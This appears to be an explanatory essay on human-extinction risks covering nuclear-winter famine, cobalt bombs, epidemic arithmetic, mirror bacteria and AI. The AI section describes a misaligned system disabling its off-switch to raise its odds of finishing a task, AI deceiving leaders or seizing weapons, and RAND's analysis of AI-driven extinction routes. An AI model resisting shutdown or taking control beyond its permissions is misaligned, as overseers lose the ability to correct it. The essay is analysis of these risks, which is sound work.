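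The last column depends heavily on what people do. It assumes that countries stop trading food and give half of their animals' grain to people, and that each country feeds as many people as it can while the rest get nothing. In the smallest war, the end of trade matters more than the soot. The researchers calculated that stopping food trade in 2010, with no war, would have left 5.2 per cent of people, about 350 million, without enough to eat. The table's figure for the smallest war is lower, at 255 million, because people in that scenario eat some of the animals' grain, and the world as a whole has 13.5 per cent more food calories than it did in 2010.

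Sharing could prevent much of the famine in the other regional wars too. If countries divided food equally, wasted none at home and fed people all the grain now grown for animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. It is hard to imagine governments managing this during a panic, but deaths on this scale would depend on how food was shared as well as on the weather. With 150 Tg, food calories would fall by about 77 per cent, and no division of what remained could feed everyone.

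The war behind the 150 Tg figure is also close to the worst imaginable. In it, 4,400 weapons hit cities, which is more than all the warheads that the nuclear states now keep on missiles and at bomber bases. The National Academies committee proposed studying wars of up to 2,000 warheads, and thought states more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. But half the soot might do more than half the damage, because once smoke is thick enough to block most sunlight, adding more makes less difference.

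The study leaves out several things that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light. It also leaves out some that would ease it, such as farmers switching to crops that tolerate cold and there being fewer people to feed after the war's deaths. Nobody knows whether, on balance, the study overstates or understates the famine as a result.

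### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly looked at what happens once soot reaches the stratosphere. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar et al., 2026) models a war on the Ukraine-Russia border that puts 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. In the model, the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year, and parts of Russia by 5 °C. The disruption lasts about six years, and about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot falls in the Southern Hemisphere (Piacente, 2026, *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*). Researchers at Pennsylvania State University used a different crop model from the *Nature Food* study and found that world maize yields could fall by up to 80 per cent after a large war, according to Firstpost.

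A nuclear war could also destroy ozone and let through more ultraviolet light, as Schell warned. Soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. In earlier models, 5 Tg of soot destroyed about 25 per cent of the world's ozone, but the loss rises to about 40 per cent in a 2025 model that includes chlorine and bromine from burning cities. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, summarise these results and estimate the harm to people's skin.

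With 150 Tg of smoke, ultraviolet light would also be blocked at first, but it would become dangerous as the sky cleared. Six to ten years after the war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics would pass 35, on a scale where anything above 11 is extreme, and survivors would burn quickly outdoors. For the smaller war, Xu and colleagues estimate at most 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. They found slightly fewer deaths than normal for the larger war, because of the early shade. Famine would kill far more people. Ultraviolet damage to crops could matter more than skin cancer, though it seems to be serious only in the most severe scenarios, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview of the research.

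All these studies start from an assumed quantity of soot, so they cannot settle the argument between Robock and Reisner.

A United Nations study may help reconcile the evidence. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent panel, now with 21 experts, to study the effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. The UN's last study of the subject dates from 1988. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the new panel's subjects include climate, radiation, farming, health and the world economy, and it will report to the Assembly in 2027. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, confirmed the timetable in April 2026 in a speech at a *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*.

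### Whether anyone would survive

Even the worst scenario in the *Nature Food* study leaves about 1.4 billion people with food. Famine also becomes less deadly as the population shrinks, because the same harvest can feed a larger share of those who remain. For hunger alone to kill everyone, food production would have to fall almost to nothing in every region and stay there until the last stores ran out.

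In the models, food losses differ widely between countries. With 150 Tg of soot, food calories fall by about 99 per cent in the United States, Russia and China, but by 65 per cent in India. Australia does better still, because wheat supplies almost half of the calories Australians would have without trade, and Australian wheat yields fall only slightly or even rise. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both countries might have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

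The sea would also go on producing food. Wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories, enough for about 40 million people, so they could not save billions. If cold, dark seas halved the catch and boats still had fuel, the remaining catch would contain enough calories for 20 million.

Some other foods, such as mushrooms and protein from methane-eating bacteria, need little or no sunlight. The *Nature Food* researchers doubted that farmers and factories could make such changes in time to affect supplies in the second year. That delay would be a serious problem for a country of 300 million, but less serious for a town with a few years of stored grain and some greenhouses.

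The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who worked on the same study, is more pessimistic in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the summary of a lecture at Stanford University. He thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and the breakdown of society could together kill ten times as many, close to the population of the planet. He compares the effects with those of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75 per cent of known species, though he notes that the impact was more extreme.

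Famine models leave out social collapse. They assume that farmers with suitable weather will still plant and harvest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited exchange could bring down food, water and power systems far from any explosion and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. Australia, for example, imports most of its fuel, so its wheat might grow well but rot in the fields if there was no diesel for the harvest. The models also assume that food is shared out with perfect efficiency, but hungry people might fight over it, eat next year's seed or divide a small supply so evenly that nobody got enough.

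Nature might also respond in ways that no model includes. The National Academies committee warned that researchers cannot simply reverse studies of slow warming, because nuclear war would cool the world suddenly and give plants and animals little time to adapt. Snow and ice reflect sunlight, so their spread could keep the planet cold long after the smoke had gone. In the worst case, the light available to life in the sea would fall by half. Researchers know especially little about how rivers and lakes would respond.

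These are good reasons to think the famine could kill more people than the models predict, but weaker reasons to expect extinction. Cities that depend on imports could collapse without every fishing village and farming valley collapsing too, and a death toll of 99.9 per cent would still leave about eight million people. Some species survived the asteroid impact without the grain stores and fishing boats that humans have. Nuclear winter alone probably would not kill every group scattered across such different places. ÓhÉigeartaigh's doubt about disasters that strike together remains, since cold, disease, violence and contamination might combine to kill groups that could have survived any one of them. No experiment can test this, so a small chance of extinction is hard to exclude.

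### Weapons meant to kill everyone

An ordinary nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but in February 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described a weapon that might not. He said in an American radio discussion that designers could adapt a hydrogen bomb to produce far more lasting radioactivity than usual, and that enough of it might kill everyone on Earth. He meant this as a warning about where weapons research was heading and did not want anyone to build the bomb.

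The usual version is the cobalt bomb, a hydrogen bomb surrounded with ordinary cobalt. Neutrons from the explosion would turn some of the cobalt into cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating gamma rays, and the explosion would scatter it as dust. Most ordinary fallout is at its most dangerous in the first hours and days, so people can wait out the worst of it in a shelter. But cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity only every 5.3 years. The dust would have time to drift around the world while still dangerous, and it would take about 53 years to fade to a thousandth of its original strength.

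Covering the Earth's surface with one gram of cobalt-60 per square kilometre would take about 510 tonnes, which is a large but not absurd quantity. Spread evenly, it would give a person who stayed outdoors very roughly 300 rems in the first year. The estimate Schell cited for ordinary fallout was four rems over 20 to 30 years. A dose of about 400 or 500 rems within a few days kills half of the people who receive it without treatment. But wind and rain would spread the dust unevenly, leaving many times the average in some places and very little in others. Thick walls or a move to cleaner ground would also protect some people, so even a weapon designed to cause extinction might fail.

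Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took up the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined the United States spending 10 billion dollars on a "doomsday machine", a device built only to destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. In theory no enemy would dare to attack, because the response would not depend on a leader's nerve. Kahn used the machine to test ideas about deterrence and rejected it, since a single fault or misjudgement could kill everyone and nobody could stop it.

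No state is known to have built either weapon. Britain put cobalt pellets in a small test device in Australia in 1957, but only to help measure the explosion. In 2015 Russian television showed plans for a nuclear torpedo that would contaminate a stretch of enemy coast for a long time, which is a regional threat.

Secrecy means nobody can be certain whether such weapons exist, but the military case for them is poor. A government that used one would kill its own people along with the enemy's. Because the device would kill everyone, the government could not use it to threaten a limited strike, and any threat to use it would be hard to believe unless the country faced destruction. By then, its ordinary missiles could already destroy the attacker. The device would also deter nobody if the government kept it secret.

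## How an engineered disease could spread and where it would stop

A contagious microbe multiplies, unlike the radioactive dust from a cobalt weapon. The final harm therefore depends little on how many people an attack or accident infects at the start, whereas a cobalt weapon would have to scatter hundreds of tonnes of dust to threaten everyone. If each case infected three others and each round of infections took five days, an outbreak that began with 1,000 cases would be only about a month ahead of one that began with a single case. Both would end at about the same size, unless the single case happened to infect nobody.

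### The arithmetic of an uncontrolled epidemic

The basic reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R is 3 and half the population is already immune, half of those infections cannot happen, and each case infects only 1.5 people. New cases start to fall once each case infects fewer than one other person, which happens when the immune share of the population passes:

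1 − 1/R

For R = 3 this threshold is two-thirds. The epidemic does not end there, because a great many people are ill at that moment and go on infecting others, though at a falling rate. If nobody responds to the danger, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, is the solution of:

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

If each person who catches the disease exposes R others on average, and a share z of the population has caught it by the end of the epidemic, the average person has been exposed Rz times. If exposures fall at random, the chance of never being exposed is exp(−Rz). This equals the share of people who escape the disease, so 1 − z = exp(−Rz). For R = 3, z is about 0.94. If the disease kills half of those who catch it, about 47 per cent of people die, or 3.8 billion out of 8 billion.

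| R | Immune share at which new cases start to fall | Share who catch the disease | Share who die, at 50 per cent fatality | People who never catch it, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 29% | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 40% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 47% | 480 million |
| 5 | 80% | 99.3% | 49.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 90% | 99.995% | 50% | 360,000 |

Even in this model, killing everyone is hard. If R were 3 and every case were fatal, 480 million people would still be alive. Fewer than 5,000 people, the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction, would be left only if R were above 14 and every case were fatal. Epidemiologists usually put the R of measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, between 12 and 18, but most people who catch it survive. If only 1 per cent of patients recovered from a disease that infected everyone, 80 million people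 would be left.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) point out in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that no existing disease combines the worst levels of contagion, lethality, global reach and resistance to treatment, though each occurs in some disease. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, but it very rarely spreads between people. The 1918 influenza reached nearly every community in the world but killed only a small share of the people it infected. Chickenpox can infect more than 95 per cent of a population and is rarely fatal. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology could combine traits that evolution tends to keep apart.

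### What the simple model leaves out

The equation assumes that people keep meeting each other as usual while their neighbours die. Halving contacts from the start would lower an R of 3 to 1.5 and the share who died from 47 to 29 per cent. Cutting contacts by more than two-thirds would make the outbreak shrink. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people stayed at home, and vaccines arrived within a year. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2 per cent of humanity. COVID-19 killed roughly 1 per cent or fewer of those who caught it, and a much deadlier disease would probably frighten people into taking stronger precautions.

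Fear could also make a pandemic worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario, proposed by Gopal and colleagues, in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and policing. In their "stealth" scenario, an agent with a long incubation period spreads to most of humanity before anyone falls ill, so nobody has a reason to change their behaviour. HIV also spread unnoticed for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, but it passes between people far too slowly to reach nearly everyone.

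The model also assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else. In November 1918 a ship from New Zealand brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there is known to have died of the disease. Such places would not have to stay closed for ever. A microbe that lives only in people disappears when it runs out of people to infect, as measles used to do on small islands until the next ship brought it back. But somebody has to impose the quarantine in time. COVID-19 reached a research base in Antarctica about a year after the first known cases, although everyone knew about the pandemic by then.

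Some people may also have a rare genetic resistance, and the disease may change. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to destroy its rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had taken over, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more chances to pick up the virus and spread it. The surviving rabbits also had more resistant young. Australia still has a rabbit problem, even though the original strain was far deadlier than any human pandemic.

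Evolution can make a disease milder, but this is not a dependable protection. Milder strains have an advantage only when killing patients limits the disease's spread. If patients pass on a disease mainly before they feel ill, their later deaths do little to slow it. A fast pandemic could also kill most of its victims before milder strains became common.

### Past epidemics and lost species

No epidemic in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. The Black Death killed more than a quarter of Europe's people, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may have killed over 10 per cent of the world's population. The 1918 influenza infected about a third of humanity, by a common estimate, and killed 1 to 5 per cent of everyone alive, which works out to 3 to 15 per cent of those infected.

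The worst losses on record are among Native American peoples who were exposed to several European diseases at once. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite estimates that the Massachusett lost 86 per cent of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95 per cent and the Western Abenaki 98 per cent. A worldwide loss of 98 per cent would leave about 160 million people. We cannot tell from these cases how well those people would manage alone, because the Native American survivors had other societies nearby, some of which were taking their land.

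Disease has helped drive some animal species to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a finding that infection contributed to 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Most of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's examples are amphibians. The only mammal they name is a rat from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, which died out soon after ships brought infected black rats there around 1900.

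Those species had disadvantages that humans do not share. The Christmas Island rat lived in only one place, whereas humans live on every continent and can work out what is killing them. A fungus that has killed off many frogs can survive on other, hardier amphibians, so it does not disappear when one species becomes rare. Smallpox infected only humans, which is one reason health workers could eradicate it. The animal cases show that disease can end a species, but it would be much harder for an agent that spreads only from person to person to wipe out humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh also notes that a pathogen could attack food sources instead of people.

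### Attempts to estimate the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from engineered disease in three ways, and called the results initial guesses. The highest figure comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05 per cent for a natural one. The researchers warn that these answers were subjective, that the people who chose to respond may not have been typical, and that nobody had tested how well they estimated probabilities.

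Millett and Snyder-Beattie's next estimate starts with accidents in laboratories that study potential pandemic pathogens. In a report, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the annual chance of such an accident in the United States starting a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four because they assumed three-quarters of the research takes place outside the United States. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

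The remaining estimate is based on the sizes of past attacks and wars, which roughly follow a power law. Each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an event rarer by a constant factor, which is about three for chemical and biological terrorism. If that pattern continued without limit, one attack in about 71,000 would kill more than five billion people. The estimate assumes one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction. A similar calculation for wars assumes that a tenth of the very worst wars would be biological.

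| Method | Chance of extinction in a century |
|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemics | 1 in 50 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law, terrorism | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law, war | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest figure is more than 12,000 times the lowest. In the last three rows, the chance that a terrible pandemic would lead to extinction is an assumption, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure somewhat arbitrary. These estimates therefore can't be used to judge whether a pandemic would stop short of killing everyone, because that chance is one of their inputs. The power law also extrapolates far beyond the evidence. In the main record of bioterrorism that the two researchers use, the only deadly attack is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, a billionth of the toll in the calculation. Anthrax hardly spreads between people,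 so its record may be a poor guide to diseases that do.

The low figures may also be too low, because they are based on past events and so leave out the possibility that biotechnology will put more dangerous agents within reach of more people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that doubt about a very low estimate should usually raise it. In an invented example, a model puts the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the original estimate. This reasoning holds only if there is some reason to take the 1 in 1,000 figure seriously.

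To judge whether prevention would be worth the money, the two researchers assumed that 250 billion dollars would bring health systems everywhere up to a minimum standard for a century and reduce the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its size. If all future generations are counted, each year of life saved would cost between 12 cents and 1,600 dollars. If benefits lose 5 per cent of their value for each year of delay, the cost is 1,300 to 52,000 dollars using the survey figure, but at least 190,000 using the other methods. Rich countries typically regard anything under 100,000 dollars as reasonable, so on the lower estimates of risk the case for this spending depends on giving great weight to people who do not yet exist.

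### Mirror bacteria

An ordinary pathogen has to get past immune systems that can recognise it, and usually needs living hosts. In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* about a hypothetical kind of bacterium that might escape both limits.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Its own parts would fit together normally, but they would often fail to fit the molecules of other living things.

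Immune defences depend on that fit. Immune cells detect many bacteria by the shape of the molecules on their surface, and enzymes cut up bacterial proteins so that the body can learn to recognise the pieces. Either step might fail against a mirror bacterium. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* says that the viruses that normally kill bacteria would have no effect on it, and that microbes that hunt by recognising their prey's molecules might miss it. The roughly 300-page technical report behind the warning argues that such organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable animals and plants to extinction.

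The final-size equation would not describe this danger because it covers only person-to-person infections. A bacterium that also grew in soil and water could keep infecting survivors after most people had died, much as the frog fungus persists in hardier hosts and continues to spread. A quarantined island would have to keep out birds and dust as well as ships. Drug makers might develop effective medicines, but they could not treat every forest and field.

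All of this is inference, since nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. The organism might not find enough to eat. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that it would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. That might stop it altogether or only slow it down, and a slow-growing microbe can still spread if hardly anything kills it.

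It is also uncertain whether the bacterium could make people ill. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports that British government science advisers saw the reversed structure as a possible handicap too, since it could interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. This is a serious reason to doubt that a mirror bacterium would behave like a normal disease. It is less reassuring if the bacterium could simply grow unchecked in the body, because people born with severe immune defects can die from microbes that do little harm to anyone else.

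The essay *Mirror Life* raises a broader objection, drawing on the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus. He argues that earlier fears about genetic engineering led to calls for bans, but that the technology brought benefits without the predicted disasters. That record is a good reason not to panic, but it is weaker evidence about mirror bacteria, because earlier engineered organisms were still made of ordinary molecules that natural enemies could recognise.

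The *Science* article estimated that the technology was at least a decade away and would need large investments. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board found that laboratories had already built several basic mirror parts, including enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus. These are still far from a living cell, and biologists have been trying for years to build even an ordinary cell from scratch. Some of the people closest to the work have stopped pursuing the goal. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. They now think research to develop mirror life should not continue unless compelling evidence shows the risks are acceptable.

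### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Scientific bodies have mostly asked for restraint. A statement signed at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar biotechnology conference opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further, recommending a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror life to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to binding rules. Most proposals would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful in longer-lasting drugs.

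Professionals who might do or regulate research on mirror life do not agree on how risky it is or whether to ban it. In a survey described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 34 per cent called creating mirror life very or extremely risky, and 36 per cent did not know how risky it was. An immediate ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms was supported by 27 per cent and opposed by 31 per cent, and the rest were unsure. But 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

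The United States has taken the firmest step so far. Its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bars federal funding for work that makes biological agents more dangerous (United States Government, 2026). A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Government agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed guidance.

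Much of the criticism concerns the rest of the policy, which also covers ordinary pathogens. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the policy will hold back research needed to prepare for outbreaks. In a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. According to the same report, no government had yet banned mirror life by law.

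A funding rule also has limited reach. The American policy does not prohibit most research done purely on computers, and it only encourages institutions that receive no federal money to adopt equivalent oversight. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous work by American organisations would take new legislation.

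## How AI could threaten human survival

Smoke and germs do not look for survivors. An AI system might, if it could plan well enough and had a reason to.

Researchers disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the present course of AI development has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of ending in human extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. Neither position depends on machines becoming conscious or hating people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that disaster could come from misaligned systems, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations or competition to deploy AI.

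### How an AI agent differs from a weapon

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Unlike a nuclear warhead, which stays in its silo until someone launches it and can then only explode, an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. If one step fails, it can try another, and its makers cannot list every step beforehand.

AI is also easy to copy. Building another warhead takes more plutonium or enriched uranium, but a trained AI model is a set of numbers in computer files. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with human expertise, which takes years to acquire and can't be copied directly. Copies also share the same faults, so a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake in the same minute, which a thousand human controllers would rarely do.

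One AI system can serve nearly every purpose, so a model that helps a student with biology might also help someone make a weapon. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite an experiment in which researchers had a program designed to find medicines search for toxic compounds instead, and it proposed thousands of possible chemical weapons. Governments can count missiles and ban whole classes of them, but banning every AI system that could do harm would mean banning most of the useful ones.

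Halting AI research might deprive people of medicine or income, which dismantling a warhead does not. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to rivals that give their AI more control, so even cautious managers would feel pressure to loosen oversight.

AI is in one respect a more fragile threat than nuclear or biological weapons. Today's systems depend on data centres, power stations and the people who run them, so they could not keep running if the society that built them collapsed.

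### People using AI to cause mass harm

AI could help someone commit mass murder without having aims of its own. The attacker would have to want mass death, and AI would have to supply skills the attacker lacked. The attacker would then have to obtain materials and equipment and turn the AI's advice into a working weapon, and the weapon would have to get past public health measures and other defences. If any of these conditions were not met, the attack would fail or stay small.

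Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI could make such an attack easier. Language models could bring together expert knowledge for people without training, and specialised programs could suggest agents more dangerous than any in nature. The falling cost of making DNA would help the same people. But the experiment with the medicine program produced only a list of molecules. Somebody would still have to make the chemical and deliver it, and it would not multiply as a pathogen can.

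Remote islands and quarantines would limit the spread of even a contagious agent, and some people would be unusually resistant to it. AI might therefore raise the chance of a terrible epidemic more than the chance that such an epidemic would kill everyone.

People could also use AI to rule others permanently. Kulveit and colleagues note that even dictators have needed some public support, or at least tolerance, because states depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. A ruler with automated factories and an automated police force would need far less public support. The result could resemble the worldwide regime that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined, which would be an existential catastrophe even though most people might stay alive.

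### Failures inside weapons and essential services

AI could also cause a disaster that nobody intended. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that as organisations build AI into essential infrastructure, failures could disrupt many services at once.

If most of a continent's electricity companies used copies of one AI model to balance supply and demand, an unusual storm might lead all the copies to disconnect the same lines. This would become a catastrophe only if the companies had given the model direct control, staff noticed too late or trusted it too much, and the manual backups failed. The blackout would also have to last long enough to stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries.

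Many people could die in such a blackout, but nothing would hunt down the survivors, and places with their own wells and generators would suffer less. It is hard to imagine an accident like this causing extinction by itself. It could lead to something worse, for instance if a faulty system led a government to believe that nuclear missiles were on their way.

Sienicki and Sienicki list several factors that affect how severe an AI failure would be, including how much the system can do alone, what it has access to and whether people keep the ability to recover. A power company that uses AI can change all of these. For example, it can let the AI recommend actions but not carry them out, and it can train its engineers to run the grid by hand.

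### A system that gains power and resists correction

Researchers worry most about a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument in roughly these steps:

1. People fail to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Whatever its final aim, the system adopts other aims that help with almost any task, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping its goals unchanged.
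3. Its abilities grow far beyond human ones, perhaps because it improves itself.
4. People notice the problem and try to switch it off or change its goals, and it resists.
5. It succeeds, because it can anticipate what they will do.

The second step does not require a survival instinct. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 20 per cent chance of being switched off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90 per cent. A system built only to maximise its chance of finishing the task would therefore disable the switch, even though nobody had told it to protect itself.

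The argument that an AI system would resist correction assumes that it is trained only to pursue its goal. Designers can also train it to accept correction, which changes the conclusion. The danger depends on whether such training still works when a system is much more capable than the people checking it.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Such a system would probably understand those values very well, but it could understand them without acting on them, just as a fraudster can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it.

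For the argument to end in extinction, the system must also have some physical means of acting and aims that are incompatible with human survival. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces one such pathway to three stages: a superintelligent AI exists, it makes weapons, and everyone dies. Most of the difficulty is in explaining how each stage would lead to the next. The paper also finds that people who discuss a sudden loss of control tend to produce few concrete scenarios. It recommends halting development early, when models approach dangerous levels of automated research, because stopping such a system later could be much harder.

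*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise that tested what officials might do if AI had taken control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. The participants thought the most important work had to be done before the crisis. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an AI or cyber attack, infrastructure that was harder to disable, and a detailed plan. The exercise provides no evidence about how likely such a crisis is, because its organisers assumed it had already begun.

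### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario they call gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over power to AI piece by piece, without any system seizing it. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Companies make coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their labour.

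If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, most income would no longer go to workers. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. Political scientists make a similar, disputed argument about states funded mainly by oil. Culture could change too. A belief that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. These changes would reinforce one another, since companies that grew rich from AI could pay for lobbying and publicity in favour of more automation.

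Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start with all the income in an economy, and that their income grows by 2 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years they are 2.7 times as rich, but their share of all income has fallen to about 2.3 per cent. This is relative disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer decide much. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy by 5 per cent a year, people can buy less than a quarter as much land or energy as before. Some may then be unable to afford food or heating even though the economy is booming, which is absolute disempowerment.

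Rising wages would not prove that people were safe. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first because people are still essential for tasks that machines cannot do, but they collapse before automation is complete.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. They show a society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas Jedlička argues that people who lost their wages and political influence would surely protest, vote, strike or organise. Jedlička still warns that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

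His objection is strongest for the early years, while employers and governments still need people, because strikes do little for workers once nobody needs them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect pressures in the economy, politics and culture to weaken any resistance, but they don't measure how strong those pressures are. The final step, from poverty to extinction, is the least certain because people have lived without much help from a modern economy before, though they needed land to do it.

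### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the RAND Corporation published in May 2025, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that his team thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out.

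The RAND team did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. It asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion about each of the three methods the team examined.

| Method | Main obstacle | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads for such a scattered population | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
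| Engineered pathogens | Communities that isolate themselves | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, or to rule it out |
| Geoengineering | Making huge amounts of gas without discovery | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

For nuclear war, the team considered AI that governments had placed in the chain of command, AI that deceived leaders, and AI that took control of weapons without permission. In every case, the size of the arsenal limited the damage. Vermeer writes that even if AI launched all 12,000 or so warheads, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and could not contaminate all the world's farmland.

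A pandemic looked more dangerous, but even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, a disease would have to kill 99.99994 per cent.

RAND judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. Isolated communities would remain, and to cause extinction, AI would have to find and attack them too. By then the AI might have no electricity, because the people who ran the power stations would be dead.

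AI could threaten human survival through geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate. Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly production of plastic, could make even the most remote parts of the planet too hot to live in.

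The report said this could falsify its hypothesis, but described AI's contribution as uncertain. Someone would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale and hide their purpose and effects from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

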